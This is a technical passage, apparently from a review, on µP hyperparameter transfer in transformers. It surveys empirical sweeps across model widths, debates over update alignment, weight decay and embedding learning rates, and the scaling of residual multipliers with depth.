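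*Tensor Programs V* also tested much greater widths, training four-layer GPT-3 models from width 256 to 32,768 with the same settings. Under µP, the wider model had an equal or lower loss at almost every point in training. The exception was a brief stretch around 100 million tokens, which the researchers attributed to noise because they had enough compute for only one seed. In smaller tests under SP, wider models eventually did worse at a fixed learning rate. The result shows that µP keeps training stable over a 128-fold range of widths. It doesn't show which learning rate is best at each width, because a rate half the best one for every model could produce the same ordering.

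### Independent sweeps up to 10 billion parameters

Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, pointed out that the GPT-3 experiment had not shown that µP preserved the target's optimum, and so swept the learning rate at every width in 24-layer transformers with up to 1.2 billion parameters. The table gives the validation losses. Adjacent learning rates differed by a factor of two in the SP sweep and a factor of four in the µP sweep.

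| Width | Best rate, SP | Loss at best rate, SP | Loss at the width-128 rate, SP | Best base rate, µP | Loss at best rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.016 | 3.706 | 3.706 | 0.016 | 3.695 |
| 512 | 0.0078 | 2.961 | 2.987 | 0.016 | 2.953 |
| 2,048 | 0.00024 | 2.574 | 7.247 | 0.016 | 2.511 |

Under SP, the best learning rate halved between widths 128 and 512 and then fell 32-fold between 512 and 2,048. Extrapolating from the first two widths would have given a rate far too high for the third. The SP models also used trainable normalisation gains, biases and the usual attention scaling, so the difference in loss at the best rates is not due to the parametrization alone.

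Lingle's largest experiment covered widths from 128 to 8,192 at 12 layers, or 2 million to 10 billion parameters, with about 190 billion training tokens per model. On a coarse grid of three learning rates, the same one was best at all four widths. On a finer grid, the best rate doubled somewhere between widths 512 and 2,048 and did not change at larger widths. This drift had little effect on the loss. The 10-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.167 with the smallest model's best rate and 2.161 with its own, compared with 2.238 with a rate eight times too low.

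Vlassis, Belius and Fomichov (2025), in *A Thorough Reproduction and Evaluation of μP*, trained 16,000 networks with between 500 and a billion parameters. They found that µP generally does what its inventors claimed, though it does not always improve performance on new data. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026) reports a smaller check, with two seeds, in which the best learning rate for a model of half a million parameters was also best for larger models in each of three architectures. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) applies µP to transformers that generate images. Of the five learning rates tested, the same one generally gave the best image quality across widths. It was close to the highest rate at which training was stable, so an engineer transferring such a rate has more reason to worry that it is too high than too low.

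Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested whether many settings can transfer at once. They divided a transformer into 13 kinds of component and tuned the learning rate, weight decay, initialisation scale and Adam's constants separately for each, on a model with 50 million parameters. At that size, a model with the best shared settings needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss. Without further tuning, the separate settings still gave a 1.32-fold speed-up on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The larger model was also deeper and trained on more data, so the result supports the combined scaling rules rather than the width rules alone. The researchers don't know whether the gain shrank because transfer was imperfect or because very large models benefit less from separate settings.

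### How small the proxy can be

*Tensor Programs V* reports that hyperparameters generally transferred from small proxy transformers once these had a width of about 256, a depth of 4, a batch size of 32, a sequence length of 128 and 5,000 training steps. The paper gives these figures as examples, and the thresholds depend on the task. For image generation, the corresponding figures were a width of 144, a batch size of 256 and 150,000 steps. Lingle's proxies of width 128 worked in most cases.

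A short calculation in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) suggests how the error depends on the size of the proxy. Let x be a hyperparameter, and write the loss at width n as ℓ₀(x) + ℓ₁(x)/n, where ℓ₀ is the loss at infinite width and ℓ₁ is the leading correction. If x* is the best value at infinite width, setting the derivative to zero puts the best value at width n near

x* − ℓ₁′(x*) / (n · ℓ₀″(x*))

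The best setting drifts by an amount of order 1/n at width n. The extra loss grows with the square of the error, so halving the proxy's width roughly quadruples the extra loss for a very wide target. This estimate assumes a smooth correction and leaves out random variation between runs, which can matter more in a small model.

Some of the error has specific causes that an engineer can remove. *Tensor Programs V* identifies three:

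- Under µP, an untrained network's output has a variance of about 1/n, which is negligible in a wide target but not in a narrow proxy. Starting the output weights at zero removes the mismatch.
- Shrinking the width of a transformer with a fixed number of heads can leave each head with very short query and key vectors. At a length of 8, the best attention multiplier was too noisy to transfer, and keeping the vectors at 128 or longer made the optima line up. The researchers recommend a length of about 32 as a general rule.
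- Functions such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs, make narrow networks behave differently from wide ones. The numbers inside a narrow network fluctuate more, so more of them land on the flat part, where gradients are close to zero. Networks with ReLU, which has no upper limit, converged faster.

The proxy also has to resemble the target in other respects. *Tensor Programs V* claims transfer only for the same data and task. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tested transfer between datasets by tuning the learning rate of an image transformer of width 128 and depth 12 on CIFAR, then using that rate on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. The rate transferred well to other widths at the proxy's depth, but not to a substantially deeper model.

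### Settings that did not transfer

*Tensor Programs V* lists weight decay and dropout among the settings that mainly prevent overfitting and so do not transfer well under µP. Settings may also transfer poorly when an engineer fine-tunes a trained model on a small dataset. In the BERT experiment, the researchers chose the fine-tuning settings by hand.

Lingle tested more than a dozen changes to the model and optimiser. The best learning rate stayed the same across widths in most of them, but not in four. Transfer held with biases, a cosine learning rate schedule, batches four times larger or smaller (with the learning rate scaled by the square root of the batch size), and SwiGLU and squared ReLU, two popular nonlinear functions that *Tensor Programs V* gave reason to think might cause problems.

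With trainable gains in the normalisation layers, which let the network rescale each coordinate, the best learning rate changed by a factor of 16 between widths 512 and 2,048. Models without gains also reached a lower loss at the larger width, so an engineer can leave them out. With weight decay in its usual form, the best rate at width 128 was a quarter of the best rate at larger widths. Leaving decay out of the proxy and using it only in the target brought their best rates closer together. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay may matter more than µP for Learning Rate Transfer*, give weight decay a much larger role in learning-rate transfer.

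Transfer also failed with Lion, an optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount at each step, but averaging the proxy's results over three seeds restored it, so the failure was probably due to noise in a single run.

The fourth case is harder to explain. Lingle widened the models by adding attention heads of a fixed size, 128, so dividing attention scores by √128 instead of 128 made them about 11 times larger at every width. In theory, such a constant factor should not affect transfer. With the √128 divisor, though, the best learning rate at width 128 was four times lower than at larger widths. Averaging over three seeds did not help, but averaging combined with 32-bit arithmetic did. A constant that makes no difference in the infinite-width limit can still matter in a narrow proxy model trained at low precision.

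Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, found a similar sensitivity in models with heads of size 64. Changing only the attention divisor made transfer brittle, whether they gave SP the µP divisor or gave µP the usual one. Their measure of brittleness extends the condition that Ghosh, Wu and Bietti proposed for transfer to save compute. The measure assumes that, as the width n grows, the gap between the best loss and its limit shrinks like n^-p, the error in the best log learning rate shrinks like n^-q, and the curvature of the loss valley changes like n^r. The penalty for an extrapolated rate, relative to the remaining gap in loss, then scales like n^(p − 2q + r). Transfer is robust if this exponent is negative, because the error then matters less in wider models. For unmodified µP, the fitted value was about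 −2.6. They used one seed per configuration and capped the fitted exponents at 2, so the sign is more informative than the exact value.

### Whether µP also gives the better model

The theory suggested that µP should produce better wide models than SP, even when each is trained at its best learning rate, because SP undertrains the embeddings. *Tensor Programs V* found this at width 8,192, and Lingle found it at all three widths in the table above. In other comparisons, SP did better.

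Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, trained tens of thousands of models in fourteen sizes, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters. They gave each type of layer its own learning rate rule and tuned the constants on small models. With these rules, hyperparameters could transfer under all four parametrizations they tested, including SP. The best combination for Adam, which outperformed µP, used SP's initial weights, a constant learning rate for the embeddings and a rate proportional to 1/n for the hidden and output layers.

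This contradicts the claim that only µP can transfer, but the best rules are very close to µP. Their learning rates depend on width in the same way as µP's, and the main difference is that the output layer starts with a variance of 1/n instead of 1/n². Earlier theory ruled out that choice by assuming that weight updates align fully with the vectors they multiply, but Everett and colleagues measured weaker alignment. Lingle had also tried SP's initialisation in the output layer alone and found that the best learning rate still transferred. The loss at width 2,048 was 2.509, compared with 2.511 for µP.

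Essential AI's blog post *revisiting neural network parameterizations for optimal performance* (2026) describes a replication with four-layer transformers at widths from 256 to 4,096. As expected, the best learning rate drifted under SP and stayed stable under µP, but the best SP model beat the best µP model at every width. Adding Everett and colleagues' learning rates to SP kept the best rate stable and gave the lowest loss at every width except 256. At width 4,096 the loss was 1.523, compared with 1.603 for ordinary SP. Each model trained on 2 billion tokens. The widest had roughly 800 million weights, so it trained on only about 2.5 tokens per parameter, far below the 20 or so that use compute most efficiently. The experiment also tuned only the overall learning rate, whereas the GPT-3 search covered six settings. However, Everett and colleagues found that their version of SP still beat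 µP when both had the same number of settings tuned.

*621 MuP*, an undated training log from Marin, an open project that builds language models, compares µP with SP. The team tuned models with 150 million parameters, then trained versions with 1.4 billion at four times the width. Dividing SP's single learning rate by four gave about the same loss as µP, and µP's loss spiked a few times during training. The team decided that µP was not worth the extra complexity.

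Kalra and Barkeshli's sweeps, at widths from 128 to 2,048, help explain why that shortcut worked. Their version of SP also scales its single learning rate by 1/n. With that scaling factored out, the best rate approached a fixed value as width grew, and the projected loss at very large widths was only slightly worse than µP's. Training was less stable, though, and the formula fitted to the loss had about three times as much error as under µP, which makes extrapolating from small models riskier. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate to the µP value removed most of that disadvantage.

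## The view that weight decay and the embedding layer do much of the work

The derivation of the maximal update parametrization (µP) assumes that weight updates point in roughly the same direction as the vectors they later multiply. Hyperparameter sweeps show that µP's rules work, at least roughly, but don't test this assumption. Since 2024 several research groups have measured it directly, and most found that it holds only early in training. These groups accept that the best learning rate can transfer across width, but they doubt µP's explanation, and some propose different rules.

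### Alignment

An update changes a layer's output most when its rows point along the layer's inputs. Let W be a weight matrix with n inputs, ΔW an update to it, and X a batch of input vectors. Kosson and colleagues define the update alignment as

‖ΔW·X‖ / (‖ΔW‖ · ‖X‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is a kind of average cosine between the rows of the update and the inputs. If the two have nothing to do with each other, it is about 1/√n. The weight alignment is the same ratio with W in place of ΔW, and it starts at about 1/√n because the initial weights are random.

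µP assumes that the update alignment does not depend on width. This is exactly true for SGD with one example per step, because the update is then a multiple of the input and the alignment is 1. The update alignment is therefore √n times the weight alignment, and a 1% change in the weights changes the output by about 11% at width 128 and 45% at width 2,048. To keep the output change the same, the relative weight update has to be four times smaller at the larger width. The initial weights are also four times smaller there, so Adam's learning rate has to fall by a factor of 16, as µP prescribes. If the ratio of the two alignments did not depend on width, the relative update would have to stay the same instead.

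Everett and colleagues express alignment as an exponent. An Adam update changes a hidden layer's output by an amount that grows like η·n^a, where a is 1 under full alignment and 1/2 under no alignment. The highest safe learning rate for the layer is therefore proportional to n^-a. µP assumes a = 1.

### Why alignment fades

Kosson and colleagues trained transformers similar to LLaMA with AdamW and measured the ratio of update alignment to weight alignment. At widths of 128 and 2,048, the ratio soon fell from its initial, width-dependent value to about 1. Halfway through a run of 20,000 steps, it was about 1 in every layer, whereas µP's assumption implies about 45 in most layers of the wider model. The ratio also fell to about 1 without weight decay.

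They trace the change to the batch size. µP's theory takes the width to infinity at a fixed batch size, but their batches held about a million tokens and their widest layers had about 6,000 inputs. An update averages one contribution per token. When the updated matrix is applied to one of those tokens again, that token's own contribution is fully aligned with it, while the contributions from other tokens are mostly random relative to it. In a layer with n inputs, each of these other contributions is weaker by a factor of √n, but their sum grows like the square root of the batch size B, so they dominate when B is much larger than n.

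For a single neuron trained by gradient descent, Kosson and colleagues estimate the update alignment as

√(1/n + 1/B + s/(1 + s))

where s measures how strongly the tokens' gradients agree with one another. Early in training they agree, the last term dominates, and the width hardly matters. With s = 1, the alignment is about 0.7 at any practical width. As training continues, s falls. With s = 0 and a million tokens per batch, the alignment is 0.088 at width 128 and 0.022 at width 2,048, which is simply 1/√n.

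Once the accumulated updates become larger than the initial weights, the weight matrix is mostly a sum of past updates, so it aligns with the inputs much as the updates do. This would explain a ratio near 1.

### Two forms of weight decay

At each step, AdamW multiplies the weights by a number slightly below 1 in addition to applying the gradient update. In the original version this factor is 1 − λ, where λ is the decay coefficient. In PyTorch, the most common software, it is 1 − ηλ. At a single width, either form can reproduce the other with a different λ. But when µP divides η by m, the ratio of the target's width to the proxy's, the decay in the PyTorch form also becomes m times weaker, while the original form, also called independent weight decay, stays as strong as before. PyTorch users can get the same effect by multiplying λ by m.

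The choice matters because weight decay eventually sets the size of the weights. Let ρ be the typical size of a weight. Each step shrinks the weights by decay and adds an update of size η. If the update is at right angles to the existing weights, then

ρ² → (1 − ηλ)²ρ² + η²

The shrinkage and the growth balance when ρ is about √(η/2λ). The relative update η/ρ is then about √(2ηλ), so in the long run it depends only on the product ηλ. The table applies this to the best settings that Kosson and colleagues found at width 128.

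| Model | η | λ | ηλ | Long-run relative update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 128 | 0.008 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 4% |
| Width 2,048, PyTorch decay | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 1% |
| Width 2,048, independent decay | 0.0005 | 1.6 | 0.0008 | 4% |

With PyTorch decay, the wide model's relative updates end up four times smaller, as µP's assumption requires. Independent decay cancels that reduction. Because the alignment ratio is about 1 at both widths for most of training, independent decay, not PyTorch decay, keeps the layers' outputs changing at the same relative rate. Kosson and colleagues measured those changes directly and found them similar at the two widths under independent decay and very different under PyTorch decay. The balance formula is only approximate, and it overestimates how long real weights take to settle.

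### The test with a billion parameters

Kosson and colleagues tested whether this affects transfer by sweeping the learning rate at five widths, up to a model with a billion parameters. Each run trained a 20-layer model on about 21 billion tokens. The learning rates below are base rates, before µP divides them by m, and the validation loss is in brackets.

| Width | Independent decay | PyTorch decay | No decay |
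|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.008 (4.030) | 0.008 (4.032) | 0.016 (4.037) |
| 256 | 0.008 (3.607) | 0.016 (3.597) | 0.032 (3.634) |
| 512 | 0.016 (3.263) | 0.032 (3.258) | 0.064 (3.283) |
| 1,024 | 0.008 (2.991) | 0.032 (2.989) | 0.064 (3.012) |
| 2,048 | 0.008 (2.801) | 0.064 (2.798) | 0.064 (2.815) |

With independent decay, the same base learning rate was best at four of the five widths. With PyTorch decay, the best base rate rose eightfold between widths 128 and 2,048, which in effect offset most of µP's 16-fold reduction. The optimiser's actual rate at width 2,048 was 0.004, half the best rate at width 128.

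The lowest losses in the two decay columns are almost identical, and PyTorch decay gave slightly lower losses at four widths. Independent decay therefore makes the best learning rate easier to predict, but doesn't produce a better model once each width is tuned separately. The drift is also easier to see here than in an ordinary sweep, because the researchers varied only the learning rates of the layers that µP rescales and fixed those of the embeddings and normalisation gains.

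Without weight decay, the best learning rate moved by a factor of four and then stopped. Kosson and colleagues explain this with the same formula for ρ². When λ = 0, the weights keep growing, and after t steps the relative update approaches 1/√t regardless of the learning rate. Relative updates at different widths therefore become similar late in training, but nothing keeps them at a useful size.

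### What µP's scaling still does

If independent decay overrides µP's scaling later in training, the scaling mainly affects the beginning. In the first steps the weights still have their initial size, so dividing η by 16 makes the relative updates 16 times smaller. The relative updates grow back as the weights shrink towards their new equilibrium size. Kosson and colleagues describe this as an extra warmup, a period at the start of training when the learning rate is low and rising.

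They tested this by leaving out µP's scaling and using the same η and λ at every width. With the usual linear warmup over the first 10% of steps, the best learning rate was 0.008 at width 128 and 0.004 at widths 512 and 2,048. Stretching the linear warmup to half of the run did not fix the transfer, but an exponential warmup starting at 1/m of the normal rate did, and 0.008 was then best at all three widths. The exponential schedule can need tuning, and it was less stable than µP at high learning rates.

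Another experiment avoided the complications of weight decay by resetting the weights to their initial norm after every step, so that the learning rate set the relative update directly. The best relative update barely changed with width in runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps, but in runs of 100 steps it fell with width, much as µP predicts. This is the most direct evidence that µP's assumption describes only the beginning of training.

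Results were less consistent for ResNets trained on ImageNet. Independent decay still gave better transfer than PyTorch decay, but the best learning rate changed with width under both. Under independent decay, the best learning rate fell as width increased when judged by training loss but rose when judged by validation loss, which suggests that high learning rates were also reducing overfitting.

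### Partial alignment and νGPT

Everett and colleagues had already questioned the part of µP's assumption that concerns the output layer. When training changes the hidden vector, part of the change in the output comes from multiplying the hidden vector's change by the initial output weights and summing over n coordinates. Under the standard parametrization (SP), these weights have size 1/√n. If the change in the hidden vector lines up with them, the sum grows like √n, and µP prevents this by starting the weights at size 1/n. If the two are unrelated, the sum is already of order 1 and the smaller start is unnecessary. This is why the best rules in their sweeps could keep SP's initial weights.

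Some differences between parametrizations in those sweeps were numerical. The four parametrizations reduce to two in theory, because the remaining differences are only in where the formulas put the constants. The equivalent ones behaved alike in practice only after the researchers dealt with Adam's ε, which distorts the updates when gradients become very small.

Shigida and colleagues measured alignment exponents in the Normalized Transformer (nGPT), which rescales its weight matrices and internal vectors to a fixed length. nGPT needs neither weight decay nor warmup, so neither can explain any transfer it shows. The exponents for the updates were briefly high at the start and ended at about 0.5 to 0.6. The exponent for the initial output weights was 1/2, in agreement with Everett and colleagues.

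No fixed exponent fits such a run exactly. Shigida and colleagues chose 3/4, halfway between full and no alignment, so the hidden and output learning rates in νGPT, their version of nGPT, scale as n^(-3/4). The embedding rate scales as n^(-1/2) because nGPT keeps each embedding at length 1, so its coordinates shrink as the width n grows. The value 3/4 is close to the measured average when each step is weighted by how much it lowered the loss, though they acknowledge that this is not obviously the right weighting. They also chose 3/4 because it transferred well, so the sweeps are not an independent test of it.

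The sweeps covered models with 12 layers and 8 to 40 attention heads (0.26 to 3.22 billion parameters), each trained for 80,000 steps. The best learning rate drifted in the original nGPT, drifted up slightly with µP's width rules, and stayed essentially fixed in νGPT. The drift under µP should be small, since n^(-1) and n^(-3/4) differ by a factor of only 1.5 when the width grows fivefold. Shigida and colleagues present their result as a correction to µP but still call it "a safe choice".

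Their exponent also lies between µP's and the one implied by the fixed-norm runs of Kosson and colleagues. When the weights keep their initial norm, a constant relative update corresponds to a learning rate proportional to n^(-1/2). The longer of those runs used warmup, which lowers the learning rate during the early, highly aligned steps. νGPT has no warmup, so those steps probably have more influence on its best learning rate.

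### A defence of full alignment

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt et al., 2025) defends µP's assumption. In theory, under SP, a learning rate that falls more slowly than 1/n should make wide networks diverge, yet the best rates in practice often fall more like 1/√n. When Haas, Bordt and colleagues trained transformers with AdamW for about 2,000 batches, alignment decreased over time and depended very little on width, which is evidence against weak alignment as the explanation for this gap.

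Their explanation is the loss function. With squared error, a larger output produces a larger gradient, and the resulting update can increase the error further. Language models use cross-entropy, which converts the output scores into probabilities. The gradient with respect to each score is the difference between a probability and its target, which cannot exceed 1 however large the scores become. For multilayer perceptrons trained by SGD with a learning rate proportional to n^(-c), Haas and colleagues proved that when c is at least 1/2 and below 1, the scores grow without limit as n grows, but the loss, the gradients and the hidden vectors stay stable. At c = 1/2, the hidden layers learn features at a rate that does not depend on width. Under squared error, any c below 1 makes training diverge.

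This supports µP's small output weights in particular. SP with µP's learning rates lacks them, and Haas and colleagues found that it did not transfer on image datasets, where the growing scores affected which learning rate was best. Everett and colleagues got good results with this mixture on text, but those results may not extend to other tasks.

Kosson and colleagues suggest that the two groups reached different conclusions on alignment because their own study measured the effect of a single update, while Haas and colleagues measured the total change since the start of training. The choice of norm may also matter. Haas and colleagues mainly compared the change in a layer's output with the most the matrix could stretch any vector. A square random matrix also scores well on that test at every width, although its rows are unrelated to the inputs. Adam controls the size of individual entries,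 so the measure Kosson and colleagues used is more relevant for choosing its learning rate.

### The embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli asked which of µP's rules produce its advantage over SP. For transformers trained with AdamW, they reduced the difference between µP and SP to four rules and tested all 16 combinations in 12-layer models. Their version of SP applies the same 1/n learning rate to every layer, including the embeddings.

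They compared the combinations on three measures. The first is the robustness exponent, which shows whether an error in the learning rate matters less as models widen. The second is how closely a smooth formula fits the losses at all widths and learning rates. The third is how the projected loss at infinite width compares with that of the best combination. The table shows the effect of switching one rule at a time.

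| Rule | SP with µP's rule | µP with SP's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | Matches µP on all three measures | Training becomes unstable |
| Learning rate of normalisation layers | Formula fits about ten times worse | Almost no effect |
| Attention divisor | Transfer becomes brittle | Transfer becomes brittle |
| Initial output weights | Negligible effect | Unstable at small widths only |

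The embedding learning rate mattered most early in training. Raising it early in an SP run removed the instabilities and lowered the loss. Lowering it early in a µP run slowed training sharply, and the final loss was still about 0.1 to 0.2 higher. Convolutional networks trained on images gave a similar result. Raising the first layer's learning rate removed most of the drift in SP's best learning rate, while a smaller output layer did not. It is still unclear why an embedding layer that learns too slowly would make training unstable rather than just slow.

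One of µP's rules is that the embedding learning rate should not depend on width, so this result shows which part of µP matters and does not refute the framework. It also conflicts less with the findings on weight decay than it may seem to. Every model in this study, under both SP and µP, used hidden learning rates proportional to 1/n and kept ηλ constant, which amounts to independent decay, so the comparison could not show whether those choices matter.

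Kalra and Barkeshli disagree with Kosson and colleagues about how necessary weight decay is. Their most stable combinations transferred reliably without weight decay, and no amount of it made the most unstable ones transfer reliably. With a fixed number of training steps, stronger decay made the loss easier to predict at first but raised the projected loss of very wide models.

### Choosing a learning rate

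The competing explanations lead to similar settings for an engineer who trains transformers with AdamW and only wants a good learning rate for a wider model. As width grows, the learning rate should fall for the hidden and output layers but not for the embedding layer, and the warmup has to be long enough. Kalra and Barkeshli found that µP's loss curves were too noisy to extrapolate when warmup was 1 to 5% of the run, and that the best learning rates lined up across widths when it was 10%.

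Weight decay is the easiest setting to get wrong. Someone who applied µP but left the weight decay λ unchanged in PyTorch would have used a learning rate eight times too low for the billion-parameter model. The exact exponent for the hidden layers matters less. At width 2,048, Kosson and colleagues varied the learning rate η and λ while holding their product constant, and the loss changed only slightly until the learning rate was high enough to make training unstable.

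The dispute matters more when training length changes with model size. The advice to keep ηλ constant comes from experiments with the same number of steps at every width. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the parameter count, as in compute-optimal training, the number of steps grows like n² at a fixed batch size. In this setting, Kalra and Barkeshli found that with constant ηλ the best learning rate fell as width increased, and that stronger decay made transfer less robust. Making ηλ proportional to 1/n² reduced the drift but changed the shape of the loss valley from one width to the next.

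In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) studied how the best weight decay changes as model size and data grow. They express weight decay as a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, divided by the total steps in the run. Earlier work had suggested keeping this fraction constant, but Bergsma and colleagues found that its best value follows a power law in training tokens per parameter. If a proxy and its target are trained with different ratios of tokens to parameters, the proxy's weight decay must therefore be corrected for the target, even if the width rules are right.

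## How the contributions of many layers add up as depth grows

µP has no rule for the number of layers. *Tensor Programs V* nevertheless tested whether settings tuned on a shallow transformer also suit a deeper one, in the same small Wikitext-2 experiments that varied the width. Most settings transferred roughly, but the best initialisation scale did not, although it had been fairly stable across width. The researchers worked around this by fixing the initialisation scale and tuning the other settings, which was good enough for the BERT experiment.

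Depth transfer also depended on where the network applies normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Most current transformers normalise the input of each block, so a block turns its input h into h + F(norm(h)). The original transformer normalised after the addition, giving norm(h + F(h)), and *Tensor Programs V* found depth transfer "fragile" in that design. It gives no reason, but a likely one is that normalising the sum also shrinks the contributions of earlier blocks. If h and F(h) are unrelated and similar in size, those contributions shrink by a factor of √2 at every block and fall to about a thousandth of their size after 20 blocks. The paper ended with the question of whether a "more principled parametrization in depth" could solve these problems.

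### Random outputs and learned changes

Before training, each block has its own random weights, so its output is unrelated to the outputs of the other blocks. Suppose each block adds +1 or −1 at random to the same coordinate of the vector. Most of these contributions cancel, and after L blocks the coordinate has typically moved by about √L, or 32 when L = 1,024.

Learned changes add up across blocks instead of cancelling. The gradient flows back through the skip connections, which carry h past each block, so neighbouring blocks receive nearly the same gradient and their weight updates push h in nearly the same direction. If each of 1,024 blocks contributes a learned change of size 1, the total is about 1,024.

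A network with linear blocks shows where the agreement comes from. Let block l compute

h_l = h_(l−1) + L^-α · W_l h_(l−1)

where L^-α is the residual multiplier. Write g_l for the gradient of the loss with respect to h_l. One SGD step on a single example changes W_l by −η · L^-α · g_l h_(l−1)ᵀ. On the same input, the update makes block l add an extra vector of

−η · L^-2α · (h_(l−1) · h_(l−1)) · g_l

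Both h_l and g_l change little from one block to the next, so the L extra vectors point in similar directions and their sum grows in proportion to L.

µP deals with the same two kinds of sum across width, where random terms add up to √n and correlated terms to n. The difference is that a block's output also becomes part of the next block's input, so errors can compound. With linear blocks, no multiplier and no normalisation, each block's initial output is about as long as its input, and the squared length of h doubles at every block. After 1,024 blocks it has grown by a factor of about 10^308. With a multiplier of 1/√L, the squared length grows by a factor of 1 + 1/L per block, and the total growth approaches 2.72 however deep the network is.

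The √L figure depends on the blocks being independent. At the opposite extreme, every block has the same weights and returns h unchanged, so adding its scaled output multiplies h by 1 plus the multiplier. With L = 1,024, a multiplier of 1/√L makes h grow by a factor of (1 + 1/32)^1,024, or about 5 × 10^13, while a multiplier of 1/L makes it grow by a factor of 2.72. Looped transformers, which pass the vector through the same blocks several times, come close to this case. *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) describes an earlier rule for them, Loop-µP, which divides each block's output by the number of passes but only by the square root of the number of distinct blocks. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) studies the cases in between and finds that the critical multiplier at initialisation depends on how the random weights of different layers correlate. It proves what happens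 at that critical scale and just below it, and conjectures that larger multipliers make the network blow up.

Training could make independent blocks correlated, which would be an argument for 1/L scaling. Yang and colleagues rejected this argument for ordinary networks. The random initial weights remain different in every block, and if the learning rate is scaled correctly with depth, the learned changes stay too small to make the weight matrices alike.

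### The conditions on the multiplier and the update

In a residual network of depth L, the residual multiplier shrinks as L^-α and the weight updates shrink as L^-γ, in addition to µP's scaling with width. Yang and colleagues worked out which pairs (α, γ) are usable.

At initialisation, the outputs of the L layers are independent, so if each has size L^-α, their sum has size about L^(1/2 − α). The sum stays bounded as L grows only if α is at least 1/2, as earlier studies of initialisation found.

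The learned change in one block's output has a size of about L^-α · L^-γ, so L aligned changes add up to about L^(1 − α − γ). If α + γ is less than 1, the change in the network's output from one training step grows without limit as depth increases. If α + γ is greater than 1, the change vanishes and a very deep network learns nothing. So α + γ must equal 1.

α also has an upper limit of 1. Above that, γ has to be negative, so the weight updates grow with depth. The small multiplier would offset this growth in the block's output, but the values inside the block would still grow without bound.

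The table shows both sums at L = 1,024, assuming that each block's output has size 1 before the multiplier.

| α | γ | Sum of initial outputs | Sum of learned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 32 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 1 |

Only the last three rows satisfy all the conditions. Yang and colleagues point out that larger initial outputs do not leave less room for learning. At α = γ = 1/2, both sums are as large as stability allows.

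The right learning rate depends on the optimiser. An Adam update doesn't depend on the size of the gradient, so its learning rate has to supply the whole factor L^-γ = L^(α − 1). With SGD, backpropagation through the multiplier has already scaled the gradient by L^-α, so the learning rate has to be proportional to L^(2α − 1). The next table gives the factors at L = 1,024.

| α | Residual multiplier | Adam learning rate | SGD learning rate |
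|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1/181 | 1/5.7 | 32 |
| 1 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |

Adam's ε must also shrink with depth. The gradients inside the blocks shrink as L^-α, so a fixed ε would eventually exceed them and suppress the updates.

Yang and colleagues proved these conditions for linear networks. For networks with a nonlinear function, they gave heuristic arguments that they expect to hold under further technical conditions. The analysis takes the width to infinity before the depth, so it describes networks that are much wider than they are deep. The requirement on learned changes does not seem to depend on how the network computes its updates. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) studies an alternative to backpropagation and also requires each block to contribute a change of order 1/L. For linear residual networks, it also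 derives α = 1/2.

### One answer for width, a range for depth

The requirements in *Tensor Programs V* completely determine µP for width, but the corresponding requirements for depth allow any α from 1/2 to 1, with γ = 1 − α.

The blocks of a residual network can start out contributing almost nothing because the skip connection carries h forward however little they add, and training can still change h by an amount of order 1. In a plain network, a hidden layer produces its whole output vector from its weights, so the vector would vanish if the initial weights were too small. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) also notes that any α in this range has a well-defined limit at infinite depth, provided the learning rate is adjusted to match.

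As with width, the existence of a limit does not guarantee that hyperparameters transfer. Yang and colleagues argue that even a limit with feature learning is not enough, because there are infinitely many such limits, but the best hyperparameters of real networks can scale in only one way. In their view, hyperparameters transfer only under the optimal parametrization. They acknowledge that nobody can define "optimal" in advance, so one has to classify the possible limits and then judge which is best.

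This reasoning is most convincing when the engineer tunes both the residual multiplier and the learning rate. If the best multiplier falls as 1/√L, its tuned constant must grow as √L under a 1/L rule, so it can't transfer. The reasoning is weaker when the rule fixes the multiplier and the engineer tunes only the learning rate. Each α then defines a different family of networks, and the stability conditions don't prevent several families from having a best learning rate that stays stable as depth grows.

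### Feature diversity

Yang and colleagues chose α = 1/2 because it makes neighbouring layers differ the most. They measure this difference with the feature diversity exponent κ. If two layers are separated by a fraction ε of the network's depth, the typical difference between their vectors shrinks as ε^(1 − κ) when ε gets small. If κ = 0, the vector changes smoothly from layer to layer, and Yang and colleagues call the parametrization redundant.

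The exponent κ depends on how the random outputs and the learned changes add up between two layers that are εL blocks apart. The random outputs add up to √(εL) · L^-α, and the learned changes add up to about ε. For α = 1/2, the random part is √ε, which is much larger than ε when ε is small, so κ = 1/2. For any larger α, the random part goes to zero as L grows, leaving only the learned part, so κ = 0.

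*Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) summarises the differential equations that describe the two cases, in which the position in the network, l/L, plays the role of time. With a multiplier of 1/L, the vector follows an ordinary differential equation, so its path is smooth. With 1/√L and independent random weights, it follows a stochastic differential equation, and its path is jagged, like that of a particle in Brownian motion.

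The distinction is sharp only at infinite depth. For two layers ten blocks apart in a network with L = 1,024, the learned part of their difference is about 0.01, while the random part is about 0.1 for α = 1/2, 0.017 for α = 3/4 and 0.003 for α = 1. So at α = 3/4, nearby layers at this depth still differ mainly because of their random weights, even though this parametrization counts as redundant in the theory.

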